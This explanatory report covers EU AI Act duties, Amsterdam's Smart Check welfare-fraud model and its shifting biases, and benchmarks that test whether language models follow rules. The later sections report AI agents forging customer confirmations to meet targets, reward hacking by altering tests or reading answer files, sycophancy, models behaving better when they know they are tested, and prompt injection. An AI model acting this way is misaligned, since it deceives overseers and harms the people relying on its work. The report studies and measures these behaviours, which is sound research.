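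In May 2026 a non-profit foundation called Aithos published LARA, a test of 12 models against European rules. ActuIA, a French publication on AI, reports that Claude Opus 4.1 did best, with around 54% compliance, and that Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 10%. COMPL-AI had earlier given GPT-4 Turbo 84%, but the two projects measure different things, so the lower scores don't show that models have become less lawful. "Percentage compliance with EU rules" has no agreed meaning yet, and a harmonised standard is the most likely way to give it one.

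### Which duties apply now

Most of the duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) describes the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that came into force in July 2026 and moved their start dates. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists, such as hiring and credit, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Until December 2027, the Act does not require the lender's supplier to have a technical file or its system to reach an appropriate level of accuracy. Systems already on the market by the relevant date will mostly stay exempt unless their design changes significantly.

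The disclosure duties in Article 50 were not postponed. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) notes that they took effect on 2 August 2026. On the same day the Commission, acting through its AI Office, gained the power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models. Those rules had already applied to new models for a year, but the Commission could not enforce them. The Office can now demand documents, test a model itself, order changes, and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

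Apart from its outright bans, the Act today mostly requires disclosure. The main exception is for developers of the most powerful general-purpose models, who must also carry out adversarial tests, reduce serious risks and protect the models from theft. The Office's powers are only a few months old, and regulators cannot have ruled on whether a high-risk system's technical file is good enough, because the Act does not yet require one.

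### What regulators can do with a file

The paperwork the Act requires gives a regulator claims to test. Suppose the lender's supplier writes in its technical file that the model refuses reliable borrowers at nearly the same rate whether or not they have recently moved. A regulator can ask for the file, rerun the test, and find that the rate is twice as high for those who have recently moved. The supplier then has to explain a false statement. If it had written nothing, it could claim that the question had never come up, and the regulator would first have to work out what the model was supposed to do.

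A provider of a high-risk system that gives the authorities incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in reply to a request can face a separate fine of up to €7.5 million or 1% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The maximum for breaking the underlying requirement is €15 million or 3%. This gap is a weakness, because a company with a serious breach to hide may decide that a misleading answer is worth the risk. For developers of general-purpose models, the two maximums are the same.

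A legal duty may also change what developers record. Verma and colleagues report that many developers regard documentation as time-consuming and optional, so auditors struggle to check data sets for bias or find out how they were processed. Buscemi and colleagues use controls to establish who is responsible for what, and tests to provide evidence of how the system behaves. Without records, an assessor might not know which version of a model was tested.

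All of this depends on somebody asking for the file. Under self-assessment, no outsider has to read it before the system goes on sale, and New York's experience suggests that a regulator finds little if it waits for complaints. The EU will have one advantage over New York, a database of high-risk systems that regulators can choose from. But the database will leave out systems that companies wrongly decide fall outside the listed uses altogether.

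### Grading countries by what their laws demand

Some evaluations score the laws themselves. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, Adarsh R S and colleagues, 2026) proposes 25 criteria for grading a country's AI policy, designed with the EU and seven countries in mind. The three parts of criterion 18, on transparency and explainability, cover whether the policy requires documentation of data and decision-making, encourages or mandates explainability methods, and considers the needs of people without expertise.

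Each part gets a mark from 1 to 5. For explainability methods, a policy gets 1 if it does not mention them, 2 if it mentions them without detail, 3 if it gives some guidelines, 4 if it gives clear guidelines and recommendations, and 5 if it sets out a comprehensive framework that provides for different types of explanation and different audiences.

No marks under criterion 18 depend on whether explanations have to be true, so the US rules on credit refusals would earn no extra marks for requiring accurate reasons.

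The criterion counts for 5% of the total under the default weights. A country that passed a very detailed explainability law could go from 1 to 5 on it and gain 0.2 points overall on the five-point scale, even if no company had explained anything yet. A country that copied New York's hiring law would get credit for mandating independent audits, regardless of how many employers published one.

Prabhakar and colleagues describe their framework as an assessment of policy "on paper". They warn that a well-drafted law can score highly despite weak enforcement, and they leave it to later research to test whether high scores go with better results. They do not publish full scores for any country. They also grade legal force separately from content, so Singapore's detailed but voluntary guidance would get 2 out of 5 for legal force, while the EU's and South Korea's AI statutes would get 5.

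Used in that way, the framework shows whether a law exists, which matters to people who have been refused a loan or a job because they need a legal basis to demand an explanation. It is much less useful for finding out whether they would receive one. The framework counts laws adopted by the cut-off date as well as those in force, so the EU could presumably receive credit for Article 13 now, more than a year before any provider has to comply with it.

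## Amsterdam's explainable welfare-fraud model

In 2019, years before the EU's duties for high-risk AI systems were due to apply, Amsterdam's welfare department began designing Smart Check, a model to pick out welfare applications that deserved investigation. The city tried to make it explainable, transparent and compliant with the rules. The fullest account is the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a joint investigation by MIT Technology Review, the Dutch newspaper Trouw and the non-profit newsroom Lighthouse Reports.

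The city had good reason to be careful. Dutch authorities had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of childcare-benefit fraud, in a scandal involving an algorithm that profiled families by risk. Most of the parents were migrants or children of migrants. The national government resigned over the scandal in 2021.

In Amsterdam, a caseworker reads each welfare application and sends suspicious ones to investigators, who can ask for bank records, summon the applicant or visit her home unannounced. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing. Smart Check was meant to take over the caseworker's first screening so that the city would investigate fewer people and a larger share of investigations would find a problem. According to Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025), the aim was to keep people out of debt, since they must repay any excess benefits,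 rather than to catch as many fraudsters as possible. The city projected that the model would spare up to 125 people from debt collection and save €2.4 million a year.

### How a caseworker could read the score

Smart Check was an explainable boosting machine, a type of model that works much like the lender's scorecard but learns the points from data. For each input, it learns a curve that gives the points for every possible value, and then it adds up the points from all the inputs. Some versions also learn points for pairs of inputs. The invented example below uses three inputs.

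| Part of the score | Points |
|---|---|
| Starting value | −0.4 |
| Three addresses on file | +0.5 |
| Has received welfare before | −0.3 |
| Assets near the legal limit | +0.6 |
| Total | +0.4 |

A standard formula, 1 / (1 + e^−total), converts the total to a risk score between 0 and 1. This applicant's score is 0.60, and Smart Check flagged everyone above 0.56, so it would flag her. A caseworker can see that her assets and addresses raised her score. If the addresses had added nothing, her score would have been 0.48 and Smart Check would not have flagged her.

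As on a scorecard, these reasons are faithful because the points are the calculation itself, but that doesn't make the model right or fair.

Amsterdam's model used 15 inputs, including previous benefits, assets, income and the number of addresses on file. The designers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxies such as postcodes, which can reveal a person's ethnic background.

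A model that a caseworker can understand may still be unclear to an applicant. *Research into fair and explainable algorithms*, from the Dutch national statistics office (CBS), quotes the researcher Tessa Cramwinckel, who found that explainability mostly means scientists can explain an algorithm to each other, "but not to the ordinary citizen".

### The safeguards

The city's entry in the Dutch government's public Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*, lists assessments of the model's effects on privacy and human rights and describes three human checks. One enforcement officer would decide whether a flagged application needed investigating, another would investigate it, and an employee in a different department would make the final decision. Staff would be trained and instructed not to trust the model too much.

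The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved the project. The city also tested the model for bias and, unusually, ran the same test on its caseworkers.

The city also consulted the people affected. The Participation Council, a 15-member committee of benefit recipients and their advocates, first heard about the plan in autumn 2021. Its criticism led the city to use fewer inputs and drop age. But in March 2022, after two more meetings, the council called for an end to the experiment, saying it affected citizens' fundamental rights. The council argued that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, so scoring every applicant was "disproportionate".

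The city went ahead anyway. Elected councillors learned of the project only in March 2023, the month the city had planned to start the live pilot. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green councillor, felt that officials were informing the council rather than asking it to vote.

### Four definitions of a fair model

The designers trained Smart Check on about 3,400 past investigations. Sennay Ghebreab, who heads a University of Amsterdam lab that the city consulted, warns that a model can learn old prejudices from such records. If caseworkers had wrongly suspected one ethnic group more often, the model could wrongly associate that group with more fraud. The city also acknowledged that labelling an application "investigation-worthy" was partly subjective.

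To test for bias, the city had to decide what counted as a fair result. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, which sets out the investigation's method, compares four definitions of fairness using results from the first version of the model.

| Measure | What it counts | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | Share of the group that the model flags | 34.6% | 53.0% |
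| False discovery rate | Share of flagged people whom it flags wrongly | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| False positive share | Share of the whole group whom it flags wrongly | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| False positive rate | Share flagged among people who did not merit investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |

The model treated non-Dutch applicants worse on three of the four measures. It treated Dutch applicants worse on the false discovery rate, because a larger share of the Dutch applicants it flagged were flagged wrongly. The city chose the false positive share because it wanted to spread needless investigations evenly across groups.

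With that choice, the city could count a model as fair even if blameless non-Dutch applicants ran a greater risk of being wrongly flagged than blameless Dutch applicants. The figures imply that the staff who checked the applicants thought about 53% of the Dutch and 40% of the non-Dutch did not merit investigation. Suppose an adjusted model wrongly flags 10 in every 100 applicants from each group. Those 10 come from 53 blameless Dutch applicants (19%) but only 40 blameless non-Dutch applicants (25%).

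### Reweighting the records

The city first tried the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts re-examined the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than Dutch citizens, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag non-Western nationals as Western nationals. It was also 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The caseworkers had the opposite biases, against women and Dutch nationals.

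The team corrected the nationality bias by changing how much each old record counted in training. It gave more weight to the records of Western applicants who had merited investigation and less to those of Western applicants who had not, and did the reverse for non-Western applicants.

Suppose the records cover 100 people from each group, and 40 of the Western and 60 of the non-Western applicants merited investigation. A common formula gives each of the 40 a weight of 1.25 and each of the 60 a weight of about 0.83, so that both sets count as 50. It weights the blameless applicants in the same way, so half of each group merits investigation in the weighted records. The model is then less likely to treat anything associated with a non-Western nationality as suspicious.

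After this change, the model wrongly flagged nearly equal shares of Western and non-Western applicants in tests on past applications. In internal tests, it was also 20% more accurate than caseworkers. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, took the result as permission to continue.

But the gap in the false discovery rate grew substantially. When groups differ in how often they merit investigation, the four measures cannot all be equal across groups unless the model wrongly flags nobody. Lighthouse Reports slightly overstates this by describing such trade-offs as mathematically guaranteed, because a more accurate model can sometimes narrow several gaps at once. The correction also made things worse for full-time parents, whom the model already wrongly flagged more often than other people. The city had not tested for bias against parents.

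Hans de Zwart, a digital-rights advocate who advised the city informally, had warned of something similar in a letter. He argued that a model that is fair to migrants on average could still be unfair to migrant women, or to migrant women in certain postcodes, and that such biases would be hard to find.

### The pilot

Over a few months in the spring and summer of 2023, the city ran nearly 1,600 live applications through the model. It checked whether the model was free of bias and whether it was better than caseworkers at finding applications that needed investigating.

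The model failed to reduce the number of investigations, which went up instead, and it hardly changed the chance that an investigation would find a problem. Bias also returned, in the opposite direction.

| Process | Nationality: whom it wrongly flagged more | Sex: whom it wrongly flagged more |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch | Women |
| First version, past applications | Non-Dutch, by 30% | Men, by 14% |
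| Reweighted version, past applications | Neither | Men, much as before |
| Reweighted version, live pilot | Dutch | Women, by 22% |

Chance may account for some of the gap between women and men. If the model had wrongly flagged 80 of 800 men and 98 of 800 women, a gap of about 22%, a difference at least that large would occur about 15% of the time even with a model that treated both sexes alike. With twice as many wrong flags for each sex, it would occur only about 3% of the time. (These counts are invented.)

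The comparison with caseworkers is also uncertain, because accounts of the pilot differ. Pulitzer Center describes a caseworker reviewing each application alongside the model, whereas Lighthouse Reports says that the model fully replaced the old screening during the pilot, so the city could no longer compare the two for bias. If so, the city could compare the model only with the caseworkers' earlier record. Either way, the pilot produced no evidence of the improvement the city had built the model to achieve.

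### Why the correction did not last

The increase in investigations is the easier failure to explain. Investigators had found a problem in more than half of the training cases because caseworkers had already picked those people out as suspicious, whereas in ordinary use caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people.

Suppose a pattern of answers is twice as common among applicants who merit investigation as among those who do not. If half of all applicants merit it, 67% of those with the pattern do, and flagging them is reasonable. If only 7% of all applicants merit it, 13% of those with the pattern do. A model trained on the first population will still give everyone with the pattern a score of about 0.67, well above Smart Check's cut-off of 0.56. The city could have reduced the number of flags by raising the cut-off.

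The reversal of the bias is harder to explain, and Lighthouse Reports does not identify a cause. The correction may have been too large. Reweighting lowered the model's risk scores for people with characteristics it associated with a non-Western nationality, by an amount that suited the old records. If the two groups differed less among the live applicants, the same adjustment would have biased the model against Dutch applicants. Nationality was also not an input to the model, so the correction had to work through other inputs, such as addresses. If those inputs were related to nationality differently among the new applicants, the correction would have affected the wrong people.

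Overshooting cannot be the whole explanation, because the bias between men and women also reversed. The city had not tried to correct that bias, and reweighting had barely changed it in tests. Something else must have contributed, such as a different mix of applicants in the pilot, a difference in how staff judged them, or luck.

A researcher at CBS who worked on fair algorithms in consultation with the city had already concluded that fairness formulas "don't always deliver on their promises". In Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination*, the researcher Hilde Weerts argues that people can only really establish discrimination after it has happened. If she is right, a fairness score based on past data is a prediction of how fairly the model will treat applicants, and a city has to keep measuring fairness once the model is used on real ones.

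### The decision to stop

In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, told the city council he had decided to stop the pilot. He later said he would have struggled to justify a pilot that showed enormous bias. De Koning and others wanted about another year to refine the model, but De Koning accepted that the city could not "definitely" say the model was not discriminating. The city roughly estimated that the project had cost €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

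Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member of the Participation Council, was not surprised, since the risk of discrimination was one of the reasons her group had opposed the pilot. The results support her on that point. No bias test could have answered two other objections. The council argued that scoring every applicant to catch a small minority is disproportionate, which would apply even to an accurate and unbiased model. De Zwart similarly questioned whether a government may legitimately use data on past behaviour to judge what its citizens will do.

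Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, points out that stopping it also meant going back to caseworkers, whose own biases the city had measured. Jiahao Chen, an ethical AI consultant who was also involved, asks why people hold AI to a higher standard than human staff, whose bias nobody had tried to correct systematically. They have a point, especially as the caseworkers' errors fell more heavily on women and Dutch nationals, the same groups the model wrongly flagged more often in the pilot. But the caseworkers' bias is a better reason to fix their process than to use a model that increased the number of investigations without finding problems more reliably.

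Harry Bodaar, a policy adviser to the city, had worked in the welfare system for decades and wanted Smart Check to make it fairer. He now rules out any use of AI to evaluate applicants.

### What measurement and openness achieved

The city found the bias only by counting the model's mistakes for each group. The model gave reasons for one applicant at a time, as a US credit notice does, and its readability does not appear to have helped expose the bias.

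Measuring bias mattered because Amsterdam was prepared to act on the results. New York employers can publish a poor audit and keep using the tool, but the Smart Check team knew from the start that bias it could not correct would end the project. The city also tested its caseworkers for bias, which gave it a baseline for comparison. Rotterdam, by contrast, told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run code to test whether its welfare model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups.

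Amsterdam's openness let the journalists design tests that revealed a bias against parents, which the city's own tests had missed. When they asked for documents in early 2023, the city handed over the code and several versions of the model. European privacy law prevented it from sharing individual applicants' records, so the journalists wrote tests, city staff ran them on the real data, and the city returned only totals for each group. In *The Limits of Ethical AI*, Lighthouse Reports says it knows of no earlier arrangement of this kind.

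The method requires trusting the city, which could have invented the totals. Lighthouse Reports saw no sign that it had, but the city could not exactly reproduce some of its earlier results. An auditor who relied only on the city's paperwork would probably have missed this problem.

### Amsterdam since the pilot

The public register now lists Smart Check as "out of use". The entry, last changed in September 2025, still describes the model as better than staff at judging which applications to investigate, and as treating most groups more equally than the existing process does. It does not mention the pilot's results. Someone grading Amsterdam's transparency from the register would find a detailed entry but get the wrong idea of how the model performed.

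The city still uses algorithms in social policy. Since July 2025 it has used an algorithm, described in Algorithm Register's *Discharge advice tool*, to select requests that qualify for municipal tax relief, with an employee making the final decision. This is closer to de Zwart's suggestion of an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but have not applied, though the tax tool helps only people who have already requested relief.

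Progress on the caseworkers' bias has been slower. By June 2025 the city had postponed a promised report on human bias in the welfare process several times. A letter to councillors drafted in 2024, City of Amsterdam's *Afdoening motie 780 van het lid Veldhuyzen van de Lijst Ahmadi-Veldhuyzen*, describes a plan to add random checks to the ones staff start when something looks suspicious. Random checks would include people nobody suspected, a group missing from Smart Check's training data. If the random checks found problems equally often among women and men while caseworkers kept sending more women to investigators, the city would have good evidence that its staff were biased.

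## Testing whether models follow written rules

Amsterdam defined what it meant by a fair model and then counted how often Smart Check failed to meet that definition. Developers of language models have written much longer lists of rules for how their models should behave, separate from the safety frameworks that govern what the companies do. OpenAI's Model Spec has rules on subjects ranging from extremist content to how briefly a model should apologise when it refuses a request. Anthropic trains its Claude models on a document it calls a constitution.

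A test of whether a model follows such rules is a behavioural measure. The tester puts the model in a situation that a rule covers, records the response, and asks a judge whether the model complied. The judge can be a person but is usually another language model, which can read thousands of responses cheaply.

### Two rules for a lender's chatbot

Suppose the invented lender gives its customer-service chatbot two rules:

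1. Follow the customer's instructions about the length and format of an answer.
2. When giving advice about a debt, tell the customer to speak to a qualified adviser.

A tester writes 20 questions about debts, and three judges vote on whether each reply refers the user to an adviser. If a majority votes yes on 17 of the 20 replies, the chatbot scores 85% on the second rule.

Then a customer asks whether to take out a payday loan to cover a missed payment, and wants a one-word answer, "yes" or "no". The chatbot breaks the second rule if it answers only "no", and the first if it adds a sentence about advisers. The tester will record a violation either way, but the fault is in the rules, and the lender can fix it by deciding which one takes priority. OpenAI's Model Spec ranks instructions by who gave them, with the company's own rules above those of its business customers and users, but this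 ranking doesn't resolve a conflict between two of the company's own rules.

### Looking for contradictions in the Model Spec

*Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) searched for such clashes. The team included researchers from two AI developers, Anthropic and Thinking Machines. They took a list of 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations, drew 150,000 random pairs, and had language models write requests that set the two values in each pair against each other. In one request, a user wants a paragraph assuring a company's board, without caveats, that moving to the cloud will definitely halve its IT costs. This produced more than 410,000 requests, about 300,000 of which differed enough to be useful.

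Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered them. Another model scored each answer on both values, from 0 (strongly opposed) to 6 (strongly favoured). The team measured disagreement as the standard deviation of the 12 scores on whichever value gave the larger figure. The threshold for high disagreement was 1.5, which is the standard deviation when six models score 5 and six score 2. The models' answers diverged substantially on more than 70,000 requests.

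The team then checked five OpenAI models against the Model Spec, using Claude 4 Sonnet, OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro as judges. In the table, an answer counts as a failure if most judges found it non-compliant or could not tell. Each row covers a random sample of 1,000 requests.

| Requests | All five models passed | At least one failed | All five failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All requests | 76.1% | 23.9% | 1.1% |
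| High disagreement among the 12 models | 39.3% | 60.7% | 3.6% |
| High disagreement among the OpenAI models | 17.9% | 82.1% | 5.1% |

The rise in the middle column is unsurprising, because more varied answers are more likely to include one that breaks a rule. The last column shows that all five models also failed more often on requests that drew very different answers, even though at least one of those answers should normally be acceptable. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the rules are often at fault. For example, when a request could serve either legitimate research or a harmful purpose, helping may break the Model Spec's safety restrictions, and refusing may break its rule to "assume best intentions".

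Harder requests may also make judges more likely to object, so the figures alone do not prove that the rules conflict. The examples the team read in full are better evidence. The team wrote the requests to force difficult choices, so the 5.1% figure does not measure how often models break the rules in ordinary use.

Anthropic's researchers examined the rules of a competitor, OpenAI, because its Model Spec was the only detailed document of its kind that was public at the time. (Anthropic published a much longer constitution in January 2026.) Publishing its rules therefore exposed OpenAI to criticism that a more secretive company would have avoided.

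### Judges who read the same rule differently

The three judges often disagreed, with two judges giving the same verdict about 72% of the time on average. Across 5,000 answers, Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48.1%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 36.5% and o3 35.5%.

The judges agreed about 72% of the time, which is less impressive than it sounds because judges who objected at random to about 40% of answers would agree 52% of the time. The judges therefore beat chance by about 20 of a possible 48 percentage points. Dividing 20 by 48 gives a Fleiss' kappa of 0.42, which researchers usually call moderate. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

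In one case that divided the judges, a user demanded the full algorithm that a bank uses to assess loans. The model replied that it had no access to any bank's algorithm and offered a simplified example for teaching. Claude 4 Sonnet accepted this response, but o3 classified the example as financial advice and objected that it had no disclaimer. In another case, a parent wanted a home-school science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and the model wrote one. Every statement in the curriculum was true, but the judges disagreed on whether leaving out two well-established theories broke a rule about being factual.

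People would probably disagree about these cases too. Their disagreements can help whoever writes the rules by showing which words need a definition or an example. They also make the compliance rate depend heavily on how the tester combines the judges' verdicts. For the requests on which the OpenAI models disagreed most, all five models failed 9.7% of the time by majority vote, and 49.4% of the time if one judge's objection was enough for a fail.

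### Models that mark their own answers

In *SpecEval*, Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues (2025) have each developer's model judge whether its own answers follow the developer's rules. They argue that a model should at least satisfy those rules by its own judgment. This method also avoids the objection a developer might raise that a competitor's model had misread its rules.

They split three sets of rules into 118 separate statements and used GPT-4.1 to write test questions, keeping 20 for each statement.

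| Developer | Rules | Statements | Questions | Answers that the model judged compliant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude's constitution, 2023 version | 49 | 980 | 81.6% |
| OpenAI | Model Spec, 2025 version | 46 | 920 | 75.9% |
| Google | Rules for Sparrow, a chatbot, 2022 | 23 | 460 | 64.0% |

Ahmed and colleagues selected the questions to draw out both compliant and non-compliant answers, so the error rates do not show how often models break rules in everyday use. The ranking is also uncertain, because each company's models faced a different test and a different judge. Google did worst on rules written for a research chatbot that predates Gemini. However, the scores hardly changed when three models, one from each company, judged all the answers, so models' leniency towards their own company's answers does not explain the results.

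The scores are more useful as evidence of whether a model that can recognise rule violations also avoids them. When a model graded its own answers, it marked between 18% and 36% of them as breaking its developer's rules. The comparison is slightly unfair, because the model was given the rule and some examples when grading, but had only its training when answering.

In December 2025, Miles Li, Benjamin Fung and their co-authors published *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents*, which put agents (models that carry out a series of actions by themselves) under more pressure. It gave 12 models 40 tasks, each with a performance target that the agent could reach by breaking a constraint. For instance, an agent might have to close 95% of the lender's complaints within a week, but only with each customer's confirmation, and discover that it can forge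 the confirmations. Nine of the 12 models broke the constraints in 30% to 50% of cases. When later asked to assess such actions, models often recognised them as unethical. Models can therefore state or apply a rule correctly and still break it when doing so helps them reach a target.

The same gap has appeared in a product. According to Ahmed and colleagues, an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 made the model more sycophantic (too ready to flatter and agree with users), contrary to the Model Spec. OpenAI blamed the way it had weighted different kinds of feedback in training. OpenAI and Anthropic later tested each other's models, and OpenAI published its half in August 2025. Anthropic reported that every model it tested except o3 was sycophantic to some degree.

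### Following a rule that leads to harm

Even a perfect compliance score would show only that a model follows its rules, which may be bad. One rule in the Model Spec, on preventing imminent harm, told models to acknowledge their lack of training, suggest safety precautions, and give only generic advice. Most models scored poorly on it. When Ahmed and colleagues read the judges' reasons, they found that several models had failed for explaining how to perform CPR, which could save a life. If a developer trained its model to score better on this rule, the model might respond to a cardiac arrest with a disclaimer instead of CPR instructions.

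Zhang and colleagues found a case in which obeying the rules could spread misinformation. All five OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines cause more harm than good. The team considers this a violation because the Model Spec requires models to present views from across the spectrum of opinion, and includes an example in which a model should write a business plan for a tobacco company without moralising. The team treats vaccine safety as increasingly contested, which describes public opinion better than the medical evidence. Many people would prefer the models' refusal to strict obedience.

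Compliance scores can also give a trivial rule the same weight as a vital one. The Model Spec said that a refusal should normally be a single sentence with a brief apology. Claude models did badly on this rule because they explain themselves at length, though a long refusal hurts no one. A pass can also hide differences that matter. When a user in danger asked how to build a weapon for self-defence, all the OpenAI models passed because they refused to explain how to make a gun from household items, but only some suggested safer ways to protect oneself.

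Models may also behave better when they recognise that they are being tested, so a good score does not guarantee the same conduct elsewhere.

Kroll and colleagues' objection to testing a model by itself also applies to these tests. Neumann and Singh (2026), in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, describe a hypothetical case in which an employee tells a workplace chatbot that he feels overwhelmed. One company's software retrieves his messages about deadlines, another's classifies the case as a crisis, and a language model then writes a reply suited to a crisis. His employer ends up with a formal mental-health report about a moment of stress, even though the model may have followed every rule it had.

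### Cheating at the task

Some of the newest tests check only whether a model does the task it was given, not whether it follows a long document like the Model Spec. In *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, Rogero (2026) defines reward hacking as pursuing an unexpected and undesirable strategy that scores highly but is not the intended behaviour. It arises because developers train models on measures that only approximate what they want. For example, a program that passes its tests usually works, but a model can also pass by altering the tests.

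*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) gives 13 models multi-step tasks with realistic opportunities to cheat. A model can skip a check it was supposed to make, work out the answer from information stored near the task files, or tamper with the software that scores its work. For example, an agent told to count the errors in 500 loan files might notice a file called "expected_errors_12" and report 12 without opening the loan files. If 12 is correct, a tester who looks only at answers will miss the cheating.

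*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations. Cheating also undermines capability scores, because a model that cheats may appear to have a skill it lacks.

### The Frontier Hazard Tracker

In December 2026 Gray Swan, an AI security company, launched the Frontier Hazard Tracker, which compares models on 17 benchmarks. iAfrica, relaying a TechCrunch report, gives the tracker's rates of reward hacking, or cheating, over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, at 0.8%. The rate was 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. OpenAI and Anthropic models took the first seven places.

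With only 25 scenarios, a model that always cheated in one and never in the others would score 4%. The gap between Astra and the two Claude models could therefore come from a single scenario, but the gaps between these three models and Grok or Gemini Flash are too large for that.

The models rank differently on prompt injection, where an attacker hides malicious instructions in something the model reads, such as a web page. Attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 2.3% of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Argon, the best result, and 94.3% of the time against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, the worst. Google's Flash did very poorly on the first test, but it belongs to a cheaper line, while Argon is Google's most advanced model. The prompt injection test matters most when choosing a model to read emails from strangers, while the first test might matter more for a model that will write and check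 software.

Gray Swan told TechCrunch that it pays for its public evaluations itself and controls the findings, but it has commercial ties to several of the companies it ranks. *Gray Swan, The AI Security Company Trusted by Every Major Frontier Lab* (Link, 2026) announced in May that the company had raised $40 million from investors, and named Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta as users of its platform. Zico Kolter, Gray Swan's co-founder and chief scientist, joined OpenAI's board in 2024. According to Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*, Gray Swan introduced 12 of the 17 benchmarks together with Nvidia, which also makes models.

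The results do not seem to favour partners consistently, since Nvidia's model came last on prompt injection and Google, which the announcement does not name as a user, came first. But OpenAI and Anthropic led on reward hacking, and somebody without ties to the partners should repeat that test.

Nvidia has also launched Model Risk Bench, which Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models* describes as a suite that combines tests with further training aimed at the weaknesses they find. This is a sensible way to fix a model if someone then checks it on different tests, because a higher score on the original tests may mean only that the model has learned them.

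Kolter hopes that a public tracker will start a "race to the top", but it has the same problem. Developers can train on any scenario that Gray Swan publishes, and outsiders cannot easily check its work if it keeps the scenarios secret. In *The Benchmark Ceiling*, Esposito and Zhang (2026) suggest keeping the current test questions private, publishing the procedures, and putting an independent body in charge. They point out that publishing procedures makes a test more valid but publishing questions makes it less valid.

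They also argue that a test distinguishes best between models when its difficulty is close to what the strongest models can manage. The leading model scores 0.8%, so these 25 scenarios soon won't be much use for telling which of the best models is least likely to cheat, though they can still be used to identify the worst.

### Do safety tests measure safety or ability?

In 2024 Richard Ren, Steven Basart and their co-authors raised a different doubt in *Safetywashing*. They used principal component analysis to combine dozens of models' results on tests of general knowledge and reasoning into one capability score per model, then calculated how closely results on each safety benchmark correlated with that score. If models rank in nearly the same order on a safety test as on general exams, the test adds little information about safety. A developer could then present an ordinary gain in ability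 as progress on safety, a practice the paper calls safetywashing.

Many of the safety benchmarks correlated closely with capability, but others did not. On a test of knowledge useful for making weapons, more capable models tended to score as more dangerous. The paper recommended that researchers report each safety benchmark's correlation with capability and develop tests that measure something else.

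A safety test can still be useful when its scores correlate closely with general capability. If more capable models give fewer false medical answers, their users are safer. Problems arise when a company attributes the improvement to special safety work, or when people assume that the trend will hold for behaviour the test did not cover.

Later tests of conduct suggest that ability alone will not solve the problem. In the December 2025 benchmark of agents under pressure, Gemini 3 Pro Preview was among the most capable models and broke constraints most often. Rogero of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns for a halt to the development of superintelligent AI, reports that more capable models cheat in more sophisticated ways. The tracker's published figures don't establish how much ability matters. Astra and the Claude models are among the strongest available and Gemini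 3.8 Flash is a cheaper model, so ability may explain part of the gap in reward hacking.

### Transparency scores beside behaviour

The tracker lets readers compare a developer's transparency score with a measure of its model's behavior. Four companies have both a score in the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index and one of the reward-hacking rates above. The third column gives their points on the index's ten questions about risks and mitigations.

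| Company | Transparency, December 2025 (of 100) | Risks and mitigations (of 10) | Reward-hacking rate, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 46 | 7 | 4.1% (Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5) |
| Google | 41 | 3 | 62.8% (Gemini 3.8 Flash) |
| OpenAI | 35 | 7 | 0.8% (GPT-6.2 Astra) |
| xAI | 14 | 0 | 50.9% (Grok 4.7) |

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI came fourth, fifth and seventh of the 13 companies in the index, yet Google's model cheated about 15 times as often as Anthropic's and almost 80 times as often as OpenAI's. The total score would have been little help in predicting which of the three would cheat most.

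The rank correlation between the two measures across the four companies is exactly zero, but four companies are far too few to show whether transparency and behaviour are related. Even a perfect match between the two rankings would occur by chance one time in 24. The index also assessed each company's flagship model of a year earlier, while the tracker tested later models, including one from Google's cheaper line. The index omits Nvidia, Moonshot and Z.ai, whose open models were among the worst for reward hacking.

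Someone looking for a pattern could easily find one in the third column. OpenAI and Anthropic have seven points each and low rates of cheating, while Google has three points, xAI has none, and both have high rates. Companies that test for risks and publish the results may also train their models more carefully. But someone who chose ten of the index's 100 questions after seeing the reward-hacking rates could probably support almost any conclusion. A fair test would name the questions in advance, score the same models on both measures at the same time, and include many more developers.

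### The case for separate scores

In *EvalSafetyGap*, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) review 373 studies published between 2018 and mid-2026 and recommend reporting three layers of evidence separately: what a model can do, how it behaves under pressure, and what its developer discloses about how it governs the model.

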